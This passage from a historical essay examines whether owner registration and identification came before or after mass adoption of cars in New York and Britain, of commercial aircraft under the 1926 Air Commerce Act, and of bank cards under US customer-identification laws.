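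By September, 715 owners had applied to register. Initials identified owners poorly because too many people shared the same ones, so in May 1903 the legislature told the Secretary of State to give each owner a number instead.

A defendant argued that the 1903 law was class legislation, since dealers and manufacturers didn't have to register the cars they held for sale, and a lower court struck it down. The appeal court reversed that decision in *People v. MacWilliams* (Laughlin, 1904). The judge read the law as requiring a number on every car that used the road, whoever owned it, and said the state needed this because some cars weighed several tons and could go faster than a mile a minute. A visible number would deter drivers from breaking the law, and after an accident it would lead to the owner and "through him the operator". New York therefore had traceability in roughly its modern form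 by 1904. It also had a limited form of licensing, because a driver who broke the motor law lost the right to drive for at least two weeks, and lost it altogether on the third offence.

Fabry's evidence shows that motorists were happy with the terms of the 1901 law, which required them to identify themselves and gave them access to the roads. The law looks like a trade, but the evidence doesn't show that legislators would have left the local bans in place if motorists had refused to register. The dates don't settle this either, because both measures came in one statute. The British case is more informative because the two sides argued about the terms in public for about three years.

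### Britain legalises the car, then numbers it

Before 1896 British law treated a car as a road locomotive, which could go no faster than 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. The Locomotives on Highways Act of 1896 exempted vehicles under three tons that gave off no smoke or visible vapour. It allowed them to go 14 miles an hour, but the Local Government Board, the ministry that supervised councils, cut the limit to 12.

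The 1896 Act made cars lawful, on conditions about weight, smoke and speed, without requiring anyone to register one. Owners didn't need a number plate until seven years later. This is evidence that the law can accept a machine before there is a register of them. But few people owned a car in those years, so it is not an example of mass use before registration.

Drivers widely ignored the speed limit. A £5 fine meant little to someone who could afford a car in 1900, and a constable on foot couldn't identify a car that didn't stop. The police and many councils wanted numbers on cars. Motorists objected, largely out of concern for their social standing, and a chief constable replied that policemen wore numbers too. Autocar's *Controversy over introduction of numberplates* quotes the magazine's complaint in 1900 that motorists alone would have to wear "the mark of Cain". In 1901 the Automobile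 Club told county councils, in a manifesto signed by 99% of its members, that English gentlemen had "the greatest repugnance" to numbers on their private vehicles. The Club predicted that the stigma would stop gentlemen from buying cars. One reader didn't want to park among his friends' carriages with a placard "proper to a cab", and another proposed numbering only bad drivers' cars.

In 1902 the Club changed its position, saying that motorists had to accept identification or live with the 12 mph speed limit, and that numbers would help the police punish the few drivers who gave the others a bad name. Hansard (1902), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that by October an MP was asking the government to find time for the Club's own bill to number cars and license drivers. The following May, John Ellis asked in the Commons whether the government would drop the fixed speed limit and require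 registration, and the minister, Walter Long, replied that a bill was coming (Hansard, 1903).

MPs were angry about cars by then. In a June debate (Hansard, 1903), Cathcart Wason called them "slaughtering, stinking engines of iniquity" and moved to cut Long's salary by £100 for doing nothing. John Scott-Montagu, who spoke for motorists, accepted identification and wanted the 12-mile-an-hour speed limit removed. Several others wanted numbers but didn't think they were enough, including a Mr Nussey, who said it was no use recognising a car's number after it had nearly killed you.

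Long's bill gave motorists most of what they had asked for. According to The Spectator, the first version abolished the speed limit outside towns and specially protected areas, punished dangerous driving at any speed and required cars to carry numbers. Hired drivers also had to hold a licence, but this was "only a form of registration" and not a test of skill.

In a debate on 4 August, recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1903), Long defended the bill by describing an incident while he was driving a horse along a country road. A car came round a corner, nearly hit the horse and disappeared while he was calming the animal. He said he couldn't have proved how fast the car was going, but could have summoned the owner if it had carried a number. He also said that most chief constables expected to control cars better under the bill than with a speed limit.

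Ernest Soares, who moved to reject the bill, called motorists "statutory trespassers", because the public had an ancient right to use the roads and motorists had only the rights Parliament gave them. He heartily approved of registration, but objected to losing the speed limit and to licences that even a deaf or short-sighted driver could get. Another MP pointed out that a London cab driver had to show some ability, while the bill would let anyone drive a ton of iron at 60 miles an hour. Long then agreed to add "some test of efficiency". Scott-Montagu said motorists wouldn't mind a test but doubted that it would help, because the worst offenders were usually very skilled. *Motor Cars* (1903), a cable dispatch in New Zealand's Hastings Standard, reported that Long had conceded both a test and a speed limit.

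Only the speed limit made it into the Act that Parliament passed ten days later. From 1 January 1904 drivers could go at up to 20 miles an hour. The *Motor Car Act 1903* required every car to have a number and be registered with a council, for a fee of £1. Councils had to license any resident aged 17 or over who paid five shillings, unless a court had disqualified them. A driver had to stop after an accident and give the car's number if asked, and the owner had to help the police identify a reckless driver. According to Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses*, a court couldn't convict anyone under the Act of exceeding 20 miles an hour solely on one witness's opinion of the speed.

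Along with number plates and heavier penalties, British motorists got a speed limit 8 miles an hour higher, a smaller increase than they had hoped for. The evidence that identification helped to cause the increase is fairly good, because the Automobile Club, Ellis and Long all described it before the vote as the alternative to a low speed limit. One opponent of the bill warned that motorists would eventually have to leave the roads altogether unless somebody kept them in order. Critics of early registration can also cite this episode in their favour, since Parliament introduced plates only after years of nuisance and danger.

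### Counting American cars and drivers

The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) lists 14,800 motor vehicles in the United States in 1901, 468,500 in 1910 and 26.7 million in 1929. The early totals are partly guesswork, and the agency says it had to make "numerous estimates". It gives a figure of 8,000 for 1900, when no state had a register to count from, and in 1901 only New York had one.

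Nobody doubts the enormous growth, though, and most of it came after registration. The Federal Highway Administration's *Year in Which Motor Vehicles Were First Registered* (1997) shows that about three-quarters of the states had begun registering vehicles by 1910 and at least 47 of the 48 by 1915. (Texas and South Carolina left the job to their counties until 1917.)

In most of the country, registration came before mass use, whether mass use is taken to begin at one car for every ten households (reached by about 1915) or one for every two (by about 1923). In the slowest states, registration may have come at about the same time as mass use. These ratios are based on about 20 million households in 1910, 24 million in 1920 and 30 million in 1930. The share of households with a car was lower than these ratios, because businesses owned some of the cars and some families had more than one.

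States were much slower to license drivers. The dates in the Federal Highway Administration's *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997) show that 15 states had a licence law by the end of 1923 and only 6 had an examination. By the end of 1929 there were more than three cars for every four households, but just 21 of the 48 states had a licence law and 13 had an examination. South Dakota, the last state, had registered cars since 1905 but didn't license drivers until 1954 or examine them until 1959. Missouri licensed drivers from 1903 but didn't examine them for another 49 years. *When Was the First U.S. Driver's License Issued?* reports that Henry Ford got his first driver's licence at the age of 56, when Michigan began issuing them in 1919. The Model T had come out eleven years earlier.

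These counts could be off by a state or two. The table dates Maine's first licence law to 1937, but the Maine Legislature's *The Revised Statutes of the State of Maine* (1930) already has a section on licensing operators. For California, the table gives 1913 for licences and 1927 for examinations. Pinski (2022), in *Right or Privilege?*, a history of the state's driver's licences, says all drivers needed a licence from 1917 and had to pass a test from 1925. Counting states also understates how many drivers had licences, because some populous states, such as Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, required them early. But none of this would eliminate the gap of several decades between the first plates and the last tests.

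Pinski writes that before California had a driving test, its licence helped the authorities trace hit-and-run drivers and brought in money. At first only professional drivers needed one, and some professional drivers liked the fees because they kept competitors out. Critics of registration worry about this kind of cost to newcomers, although in California it came from the licence, not the vehicle register.

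| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First public use | 1890s | 1890s |
| First compulsory identification, with a record of owners | 1901 (New York) | 1904 |
| First licence for ordinary drivers | 1903 (Massachusetts and Missouri) | 1904 |
| First test for ordinary drivers | 1908 (Rhode Island) | 1935 |
| First compulsory insurance | 1927 (Massachusetts) | 1931 |
| Mass use | About 1915 to 1923 | 1930s to 1960s |
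| Permission for a contested use | 1901 (New York ends local bans) | 1896 (12 mph), 1904 (20 mph) |

The American dates are for the first state to act, so they make the country look quicker than it was.

### Paying the victim

Compulsory insurance came long after number plates. In Britain, the Road Traffic Act 1930 required drivers to have insurance from the start of 1931, 27 years after plates became compulsory. Massachusetts required plates from 1903 and insurance from 1927. New York didn't require insurance until the 1950s, more than half a century after its first registration law.

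The register did prove useful once legislators wanted to require insurance. Massachusetts made proof of insurance a condition of registering a car, so officials could refuse to register uninsured owners without stopping cars on the road. Hadfield expects registers to work this way, as a base for later rules. But Massachusetts had kept its register for 24 years before it required insurance, so having one did not lead legislators to act quickly.

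From 1929, California courts could suspend the licence of a driver who failed to pay damages after a crash. Pinski traces how the state went on to suspend the licences of people who owed court fines or child support and, in the 1990s, of people who had played truant or painted graffiti. In 2017 the legislature ended suspensions for unpaid traffic fines. By then the driver's licence had also become the ordinary way for Americans to prove who they were, though the state had not started issuing it for that purpose.

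### Tests, early and late

Britain began testing drivers in 1935, 32 years after Long had promised to. *History of road safety, The Highway Code and the driving test*, a British government account, says the 1903 licence had served "purely" to identify vehicles and their drivers. Voluntary tests began on 16 March to avoid a rush when the test became compulsory on 1 June. It applied only to people who had started driving on or after 1 April 1934, so most existing drivers never had to take it. About 246,000 people applied, and 63% passed. Examiners had no test centres, so they met candidates at places like railway stations and town halls.

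By this time Britain had about 2.4 million vehicles, and 7,343 people had died on its roads in a single year. Even so, the law was controversial. Country Life reports objections about drivers' civil liberties, and an argument that road deaths didn't deserve such a fuss when 6,000 people a year committed suicide.

Driving tests could have come earlier. Scott-Montagu told the Commons in 1903 that drivers in France and Germany already had to pass an examination on the engine and on handling the car. eTags, an American vehicle registration company, says only that Paris is "believed" to have assigned numbers in 1893, but histories of motoring commonly quote a police ordinance of that August which required a plate with the owner's name, address and number. They usually add that the same ordinance required drivers to have a certificate of competence. If so, Paris introduced identification and testing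 together, when hardly anyone had a car. France was also Europe's leading car maker around 1900, so early tests can't have held the industry back much. The long gap between plates and tests occurred in Britain and most American states, and it would be a mistake to treat it as normal for a new technology.

### Did tests and licences save lives?

The Driver & Vehicle Standards Agency said in a press release, *80th anniversary of the driving test* (2015), that the test "has helped to save thousands of lives", but it cited no study. Britain's road death rate did fall a lot, from about 31 per 10,000 vehicles in the year with 7,343 deaths to about one per 10,000 in 2008. But a 30-mile-an-hour limit in towns also began in 1935, safety glass became compulsory in 1937, and drink-drive limits, motorways and better cars followed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the test produced.

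The evidence on more recent licensing rules is better. Between the early 1990s and 2002, many American states introduced graduated licensing, which gives new drivers a restricted licence before a full one. Dee et al. (2005), in *Graduated driver licensing and teen traffic fatalities*, found that it cut traffic deaths among 15- to 17-year-olds by at least 5.6%, with a larger effect in states with stricter rules. They found no sign that these teenagers had more accidents later, when they got full licences. The states changed their rules at different times, which makes this fairly good evidence that graduated licensing caused the fall in deaths.

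The results for older drivers are less encouraging. Tefft (2014), in *Driver License Renewal Policies and Fatal Crash Involvement Rates of Older Drivers*, found no difference in crash rates between states that made doctors report drivers they were worried about and states that didn't. But no state introduced or repealed such a law during the study period, so Tefft couldn't compare crashes before and after a change in the law.

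Neither study is about the first licences or tests. American states introduced examinations between 1908 and 1959, so someone could make the same kind of comparison for deaths if the records from those years are good enough. Until then, the safest conclusion is that a well-designed licence can save lives. We can infer little from this about the value of a licence that any adult could buy for five shillings, and even less about the value of number plates.

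### Why people bought cars

The Automobile Club's prediction that plates would put people off buying cars was plainly wrong, but that doesn't mean plates encouraged them to buy. Britain and the United States both had plates early. Britain required plates and driving licences nationwide from 1904, while the American states took until about 1915 to all register cars and mostly didn't license ordinary drivers. Yet by about 1930 the United States had a vehicle for every five people and Britain had one for roughly every twenty, so earlier identification and stricter licensing did not cause the gap.

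Price is the obvious candidate to explain why car ownership spread. Scott-Montagu predicted in June 1903 that cars costing £100 to £150 would spread to people who then drove pony carts. This happened quickly in America, where Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 in 1908 to under $300 by the mid-1920s. By then, most American buyers of new cars were paying in instalments. In Britain, according to the government's history of the driving test, motoring "really took off" only in the 1960s, when cars became more affordable.

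Better roads mattered as well. Pinski notes that motorists benefited from the paving that cyclists had campaigned for. Paving also dealt with dust, which number plates could not reduce. Long told the Commons that dust from cars had made many roadside houses almost uninhabitable in summer.

Plates better explain why the law allowed all this to happen. Pinski argues that early American motorists helped write rules they could accept because they feared that cities would ban cars, as some had banned steam-powered vehicles. Motoring groups also blamed accidents on a reckless minority, whom the authorities could punish while everyone else kept driving. The Automobile Club had made the same argument in 1902, and it is more convincing when the police can find the reckless drivers. If this is right, identification reduced the risk of a ban or a severe speed limit while few people owned cars and many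 opposed them.

It is hard to test this by checking whether car ownership grew faster in states that began registration early, because most ownership figures come from the registers and there are only estimates for the years before. Every American state also had plates before it reached mass car ownership, so the American record can't show whether plates were necessary.

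## Aircraft: registration, certification and airmail

American aviation is probably the best historical case for registering a technology early. On 31 December 1926 the federal government ordered commercial aircraft that flew between states to carry an identification number and pass an inspection, and their pilots to get licences. Scheduled airlines in the United States carried fewer than 6,000 passengers that year and about 375,000 in 1930. The industry had asked for the rules, and an aviation association soon credited them with part of the industry's growth.

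Aircraft are a difficult case because the US federal government introduced registration numbers, inspections and pilots' tests together, whereas Britain and most American states introduced car number plates decades before driving tests. At the same time, the federal government was paying private companies to carry the mail and putting up beacons to guide planes at night.

### Flying without a federal register

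Connecticut passed the first state aviation law in 1911, less than eight years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Owners had to register and number their aircraft, and pilots needed a licence and had to pay for any injuries they caused. Most states were slow to act, Downs writes in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. Pilots could also get a licence under the rules of the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, a Paris-based federation of aero clubs. In 1911, Harriet Quimby became the first American woman to hold one. But nearly all pilots before the First World War were unlicensed, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's history *The First U.S. Federal Pilot License*.

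In October 1919 the victors of the First World War signed a convention on air navigation in Paris. Under it, an aircraft took the nationality of the country that registered it, and only one country could register it at a time. To fly abroad, it needed nationality and registration marks, a certificate of airworthiness and a licensed crew. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Johnson (2011) points out in *Taking Off*, a dissertation on American aviation policy, that the US federal government still had no power to license pilots or declare an aircraft airworthy.

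Americans flew anyway, and in May 1918 the Army began a regular airmail service, which it later handed to the Post Office. By 1924 the mail took 35 hours from New York to California, three days less than the fastest train, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*. By 1925 Post Office planes were carrying 14 million letters and packages a year. The Post Office employed the pilots and owned the planes, so it didn't need a public register to know who was flying which plane.

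Others bought surplus military planes for a few hundred dollars and toured the country, performing stunts and selling rides. TIME's *Dangerous Gypsies* reports figures from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the industry's trade association. Americans operated 1,200 civilian planes in 1922, half of them owned by established companies with repair shops, inspections and experienced pilots. These companies had 12 accidents, which injured 7 people, while the travelling pilots had 122, which injured 100.

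A tenfold difference is hard to dismiss, even though the Chamber had an interest in making its members look good and its figures don't show how far each group flew. A federal register can't have caused the difference, because neither group was on one.

The stunt pilots also complicate the claim that registration came before people took up flying. In 1926 the Chamber published a survey that counted about 200,000 American air passengers in a year. TIME called the figure misleading because it included people going up for trial spins at amusement parks. These people had still paid to fly, and there were more of them than the scheduled airlines carried in all of 1929.

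Scheduled passenger service had existed too. From 1920, the airline Aeromarine carried nearly 10,000 passengers on more than 2,000 scheduled flights, mostly by flying boat around Florida, Cuba and the Bahamas. Four passengers drowned when one of its planes crashed off the Florida coast, and the company closed in 1924, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Pioneering Years*.

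### Why the industry wanted rules

The Air Mail Act of February 1925, often called the Kelly Act, let the Post Office hire private companies to carry the mail. The railways had complained that they were losing mail revenue to a government service that ran at a loss. By the end of the year the Post Office had awarded nine contracts and advertised three more routes, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*, an official survey.

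Downs thinks the Kelly Act made some kind of federal regulation inevitable because it drew big business into aviation. Investors were putting money into airlines that could not get liability insurance, had almost no airports and faced a sceptical public. The official survey cites a committee of engineers and Commerce Department officials who blamed the slow growth of American civil aviation on the lack of "a definite legal status" and a settled government policy. FAA (2012) likewise traces the legislation to leaders of the industry, who thought commercial flying would fall short of what it could become unless the federal government stepped in.

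Established firms had another reason to want inspections. In 1919 Alfred Lawson built a multi-engine passenger plane, but it didn't sell because surplus military aircraft were much cheaper. American manufacturers produced only 302 planes in 1921. A rule that kept worn-out surplus planes from carrying paying passengers would have protected both the public and anyone trying to sell a new plane. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation the only industry that favoured its own regulation. Downs thinks this was not quite accurate, and critics of entry costs would not be surprised that an industry favoured its own regulation.

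In September 1925, President Calvin Coolidge asked the banker Dwight Morrow to lead an inquiry. The Morrow Board heard 99 witnesses, half of them fliers, and reported a little over two months later. It recommended that the federal government inspect and certify aircraft, license pilots, maintain navigation aids and set up a civil aviation bureau in the Department of Commerce. These recommendations were mainly about safety and infrastructure, though a register would help to carry them out.

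Congress argued mostly about which flights the law should cover. The House wanted to regulate all flying, while the Senate wanted to regulate only flights between states or abroad. The final bill limited federal licensing to interstate and foreign flights but made everyone using the airways follow federal traffic rules. Some congressmen also objected that the bill took away landowners' rights to the air above their property. The Air Commerce Act, which Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926, gave the public a right to fly above a minimum safe altitude, as long as they complied with the Act. The same Act that permitted this contested use also provided for registration, much as New York had done when it opened its roads to cars in 1901.

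By then private companies were flying the mail. Varney Air Lines had begun its service between Washington state and Nevada on 6 April, more than six weeks before the Act.

### What owners and pilots had to do

U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act of 1926* (1926) told the Secretary of Commerce to register an eligible aircraft "if the owner requests such registration", but it also made it unlawful to fly an unregistered American aircraft in interstate or foreign air commerce. This covered carrying people or goods for hire, flying on company business, and flying to another state to do business there, so the rule applied to stunt pilots who crossed state lines to sell rides.

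Only American citizens, companies under American control and public bodies could register an aircraft. Once an aircraft was registered, it and its crew needed certificates. An owner who stayed out of interstate commerce could avoid both registration and certification.

The regulations of December 1926 set detailed requirements, some of which Parks (2011) quotes in *The first regulations*. The government could ask manufacturers for design data, and a fully loaded aircraft had to fly five figure-eights around two pylons without its height varying by more than 200 feet. What the regulations called an aircraft licence was therefore largely a safety certificate. A private pilot needed ten hours of solo flying and had to land within 200 feet of a line chosen by the examiner. Mechanics who repaired commercial aircraft also needed licences.

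Owners, pilots and mechanics had until 1 March 1927 to apply, a deadline the government later extended to 1 May. Those who applied in time could carry on as before until 1 July. Failure to apply carried a $500 fine, about the price of a surplus plane, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short biography of the lawyer who helped draft the Act and then ran the new Aeronautics Branch. If the owner or the pilot in command broke the rules, the penalty also became a claim on the aircraft, which officials could seize even if the owner was hard to find.

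Aircraft used only for pleasure or other noncommercial purposes could still fly without a federal licence, even across state lines. So could commercial aircraft that stayed within one state, although state law might still apply to them. The federal traffic rules covered unlicensed aircraft and could require identification.

So a plane could have a number without having passed an inspection, and many did. *Rules of the road* (Parks, 2015) reports that by the end of 1927 the government had licensed 681 aircraft and assigned numbers to another 908. A further 2,218 applications were pending. The government had also licensed 1,572 pilots, and another 2,573 had applied.

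An aircraft's number today lets people find its maintenance and incident history, and something similar was true of licensed aircraft in 1927. The owner had to keep a log book and send the Secretary of Commerce a quarterly summary of how far the aircraft had flown and how long each engine had run. The Department also investigated accidents and published their causes. The aircraft register fits Hadfield's view of a register as a base for other rules better than the early car registers do, because legislators didn't take decades to use it that way.

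### What filled the planes

The Aircraft Industries Association of America's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) collects official figures for these years.

| | Airline passengers | Fare per mile (cents) | Lighted airways (miles) | Radio range stations | Licensed pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 5,782 | 12 | 2,041 | – | – |
| 1927 | 8,661 | 10.6 | 4,468 | – | 1,572 |
| 1928 | 47,840 | 11 | 6,988 | – | 4,887 |
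| 1929 | 159,751 | 12 | 12,448 | 9 | 10,287 |
| 1930 | 374,935 | 8.3 | 15,258 | 33 | 15,280 |
| 1931 | 469,981 | 6.7 | 17,512 | 47 | 17,739 |

The Centennial of Flight Commission gives a slightly higher passenger figure for 1929, about 173,000. The early pilot figures partly reflect officials working through a backlog of applications. The Census Bureau's *Airports, Aircraft, Pilots, and Miles Flown* lists 2,740 civil aircraft in 1927 and 9,922 in 1929, and these figures may also partly reflect a backlog.

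Aviation clearly fits the simplest reading of the claim, that registration came before adoption. Even in 1930, the airlines carried only about one passenger for every 330 Americans, and they didn't carry 10 million in a year until after the Second World War.

The biggest proportional jump in passengers came in 1928, the first full year under the new rules, but annual figures can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of Charles Lindbergh's solo flight from New York to Paris in May 1927. Lindbergh made the flight three weeks after the deadline for licence applications, in a plane with the registration mark N-X-211. It made him famous around the world and set off a rush to invest in aviation. Investment in aviation stocks tripled between 1927 and 1929, and the government issued 20,400 student pilot certificates in 1929, up from 545 in 1927.

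The effect of airmail is easier to separate because an experiment tested whether an airline could survive on passenger fares alone. The Guggenheim fund for aeronautics gave Western Air Express $180,000 for the test. In its first year the service carried 5,000 passengers between Los Angeles and San Francisco with a flawless record for safety and punctuality, but it couldn't survive without airmail. Johnson also concludes that airlines at the time could not profit from passengers alone. Safe flying under federal rules was therefore not enough to sustain an airline, even if the rules made people more willing to fly.

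Beacons mattered mainly because they let planes carry mail through the night. The Post Office had lit more than 2,000 miles of airway by 1926, and the Aeronautics Branch extended the system across the continent by January 1929. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the airlines were too small to maintain the airways themselves. Passengers gained less at first. At the end of the 1920s, crossing the country was still faster by train, partly because passenger planes could not fly safely at night. Radio range stations, which let pilots hear whether they were on course, can't explain much of the growth before 1930, because there were only nine in 1929.

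Passengers also had better planes. The first aircraft to receive a federal type certificate, in March 1927, was an open biplane with three seats. The Ford Trimotor 5-AT, introduced in 1928, was made of metal and carried 14 or 15 people in a cabin. Lighter and more powerful engines had been coming onto the market before the Act, and in 1925 Henry Ford had bought the company that designed the metal planes.

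The number of passengers rose almost 28-fold between 1926 and 1929. Fares were the same in 1929 as in 1926, so cheaper tickets don't explain this first part of the boom. They probably explain much of the next part, between 1929 and 1931, when the fare per mile fell by 44% and the number of passengers nearly tripled despite the worst economic slump in the country's history.

The National Aeronautic Association gave the Aeronautics Branch its Collier Trophy for 1928, writing in the citation that "Commercial flying could not have progressed to the stage it now occupies" without the Branch's work. The association's people knew the industry well, but MacCracken, who ran the Branch, had sat on the association's board until 1926. The association also listed airways, landing fields, night flying aids, weather services and airports alongside the licensing of pilots and planes. It praised the examinations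 that came with those licences but didn't mention identification numbers.

### The number or the inspection

Inspection is more likely than registration to have won over passengers, because they feared crashes and a registration number does little to prevent them. It also does little to help find the culprit, since a pilot who crashes is usually still at the scene, unlike a hit-and-run driver or someone flying a drone from a distance. A number is more useful for reporting a pilot who flies too low over a town and then flies off, and for tracking which aircraft have passed inspection.

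The 1922 accident figures support this view, since the safer companies inspected their own planes. Comparing accident rates before and after 1926 would be better, but there is no good series for airlines. The Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003) gives no rate of fatal airline accidents before 1948.

The Army's air arm, which the Act didn't regulate, had 0.58 fatal accidents per 1,000 flying hours in the fiscal year 1921 and 0.17 in 1926, a fall of about 70%, according to the Aircraft Industries Association. The rate was 0.11 in 1930. Military flying became much safer before civil regulation began, and it is reasonable to suppose that better planes and training would have made civil flying safer too. This is evidence that safety could improve without a public register, but not that a country could do without inspections, because the Army could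 inspect its own planes and train its own pilots.

Insurance provides further, though late, evidence, which suggests that registration alone was not enough for insurers to treat all aircraft alike. By 1945, federal law required both scheduled airliners and private planes to be registered. Life insurers generally covered passengers on scheduled airlines without restriction, but many of their ordinary policies still excluded private flying, and some companies wanted an extra premium for it. Insurers made this distinction because private planes crashed more often.

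Any large inspection scheme, including the one in the 1926 Act, needs a register, because inspectors have to record which aircraft passed. Registration is then one part of certification, and an easy part. A country that copied only the registration numbers would have ended up with something like the 908 American aircraft that had a number but no licence at the end of 1927.

### Europe's earlier start

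European governments regulated aviation sooner than the United States did, and Europe had regular airlines sooner. Britain had banned civil flying during the First World War. When it became legal again on 1 May 1919, owners had to register their aircraft, pilots needed licences, and aircraft carrying paying passengers needed certificates of airworthiness. A daily service between London and Paris began that August, seven weeks before governments signed the Paris Convention. Registration in Britain therefore came before any post-war civil flying, including both the contested use and mass use, which makes Britain a clearer example than any American one.

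The United States had no aircraft register, but that may not be why it fell behind Europe. The engineers and officials who complained about aviation's legal status came close to blaming the lack of a register. The Morrow Board agreed that Europe was ahead in carrying passengers and cargo, but blamed America's lack of infrastructure. Johnson emphasises ownership, noting that virtually every European country nationalised its airlines between the wars.

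The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics' *Twelfth annual report*, for the year to June 1926, concluded that the United States led the world in the private ownership and operation of aircraft. The country had reached this position before anyone had to apply for a federal licence, and the committee expected the new Act to take time to produce results. The lack of a federal register evidently hadn't stopped Americans from buying and flying planes. The country still lacked airlines that could run scheduled passenger services and stay solvent.

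Britain had the same problem even though it had a register. Its airlines met the government's safety rules but competed on the Paris route with French companies that received generous subsidies. By the end of February 1921, every British airline had stopped flying. The government then agreed to pay subsidies, and British planes were back on the route in March. The rules on registration and airworthiness did not change during this time.

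## Payments: cards, mobile money and customer identification

A card payment requires an account number because the bank has to know whose balance to change. If that number counts as identification, then identification comes before every card payment by definition, much as registration does for a company that doesn't legally exist until it registers. But banks issue account numbers for their own purposes, whether or not the law requires them. The more interesting question is whether the legal duty to identify customers came before people took up cards and accounts.

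### Cards in the post

Department stores, railroads and other merchants began issuing credit cards in the early twentieth century, according to Federal Reserve History's *Electronic Point-of-Sale Payments* (2024). It dates Diners Club, whose card worked at many businesses, to 1949, while other histories give 1950, when customers began using the card. Bank of America launched BankAmericard, now Visa, in California in 1958 and began licensing it to other banks in 1966.

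Bank of America began by mailing about 60,000 cards to people in Fresno who hadn't asked for them. According to Joseph Nocera's history of American consumer finance, *A Piece of the Action*, the bank chose Fresno partly because 45% of the city's families already did business with it. The bank therefore already knew many of the new cardholders.

*Plastic Capitalism* (Vanatta, 2024) describes how banks mailed tens of millions of unsolicited credit cards between 1966 and 1970 because they feared that customers would keep whichever card reached them first. People who wanted credit had previously faced an interview with a credit manager, which the magazine *Bankers Monthly* compared to the interrogation of a prisoner of war. The mailings did away with this interview, and because banks also bought lists of names, they did not know many of the people who received cards.

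Vanatta's article in Financial History (2024) cites a 1967 survey in which only 54% of banks had checked people's credit before mailing them cards. Congress later heard that closer to 80% of banks had failed to make adequate checks. One journalist estimated that by 1970 banks, oil companies and stores had mailed over 100 million unsolicited cards, more than one per household. Some went to children, pets and dead people, and thieves stole others from the mail.

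So the banks relaxed their own checks on customers when they were trying hardest to spread the card. Mailing people cards did not ensure that they would use them, though. In 1970, 51% of American families had a credit card of some kind but only 16% had a bank card, according to Federal Reserve figures reported by News On 6 (2000).

### One statute, two kinds of protection

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-508* (1970), which became law on 26 October 1970, dealt with both stolen cards and bank records. The amended text of the U.S. Congress' *Consumer Credit Protection Act* (1968) gives the same date for the new credit card provisions. These provisions banned unsolicited cards immediately. From late January 1971, they also capped a cardholder's liability for a thief's purchases at $50 and removed liability for purchases made after the cardholder had reported the loss.

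An issuer couldn't collect even the $50 unless it had provided some way to identify the authorised user, such as a space for a signature. The limit on losses therefore relied on identification, but this helped shop assistants spot impostors and gave the government no information about the cardholder.

The part of the statute known as the Bank Secrecy Act required every insured bank to keep records, in whatever form the Treasury chose, of the identity of each account holder and of anyone allowed to sign cheques or make withdrawals. The stated reason was that such records had "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations". The statute's findings don't mention making customers more willing to use banks. The Treasury's rules took effect in July 1972, about a year and a half after the $50 limit.

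Congress extended loss limits to debit cards and other electronic transfers in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, part of the *Financial Institutions Regulatory and Interest Rate Control Act of 1978*. The limit was again $50 if the customer reported a lost card within two business days of noticing, and $500 otherwise. A customer who failed to report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of receiving a statement that showed them could lose everything taken after that. By then bank cards had spread a good deal. The Financial Express' *Developments in the pricing of credit card services* puts the share of families with one at 38% in 1977.

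In December 1998 four federal regulators proposed a much stricter "Know Your Customer" rule, which would also have required banks to find out where customers' money came from and watch for transactions that didn't fit a customer's usual pattern. One regulator received more than 250,000 comments, nearly all hostile. In March the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that the rule struck the wrong balance (OCC, *Comptroller Says "Know-Your-Customer" Rule Should Be Rejected*, 1999). The regulators withdrew it later that month (OCC (1999)).

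The terrorist attacks of September 2001 led Congress to pass the USA PATRIOT Act, signed on 26 October 2001. Section 326 required regulators to make banks verify the identity of anyone opening an account. The regulators published the rule on 9 May 2003, according to the OCC's *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering (BSA/AML)* (2003), and banks had until 1 October to comply. A bank had to obtain a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, usually a social security number, and check enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was.

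Bertaut and Haliassos (2006), in *Credit Cards*, found that almost 73% of American households already had a bank card in 2001.

| | Change in the rules | Families with a bank card |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Ban on unsolicited cards, $50 loss limit, duty to keep identity records | 16% (1970) |
| 1978 | Loss limits for debit cards and electronic transfers | 38% (1977) |
| 1999 | Regulators withdraw the "Know Your Customer" proposal | 68% (1998) |
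| 2003 | Banks must verify new customers' identities | Almost 73% (2001) |

Whether customer identification came before mass use depends on which rule is counted, so supporters and critics of early registration could each pick the date that suits them. The 2003 identification rule came after mass use. The 1970 record-keeping duty came before mass use of bank cards, but long after most of the country had begun using banks.

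### Did banks already know their customers?

A supporter can reply, with good evidence, that the 2003 rule only wrote down what banks had been doing for decades. The 1970 statute states that records banks kept of their customers' identities "have been of particular value" to investigators, so at least some banks had such records before the law required them. U.S. Treasury's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003) states that banks generally took extensive measures to verify identity "as a matter of good business practice". An earlier Treasury rule already required banks to collect taxpayer numbers for deposit accounts, and regulators kept it in force until the 2003 rule replaced it so that there would be no gap.

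The reply works well for deposit accounts but less well for the cards of the late 1960s. A bank that bought a mailing list had names and addresses, which were enough to send bills, but it often did not know whether the people listed existed or could pay. Still, a lender who wants to be repaid has reason to find out who the borrower is, and banks that skipped this step lost money to fraud.

This kind of identification probably helped cards to spread, because it let banks lend to people they had never met. Between 1983 and 2001, the share of households with less than a high school education that had a bank card doubled from 21% to 42%. Bertaut and Haliassos attribute the growth at lower incomes and education levels partly to better credit scoring, which uses a person's record with earlier lenders to predict whether they will repay. A lender can use a credit score only if it can match the applicant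 to the right record. But private companies kept those records because lenders paid for them.

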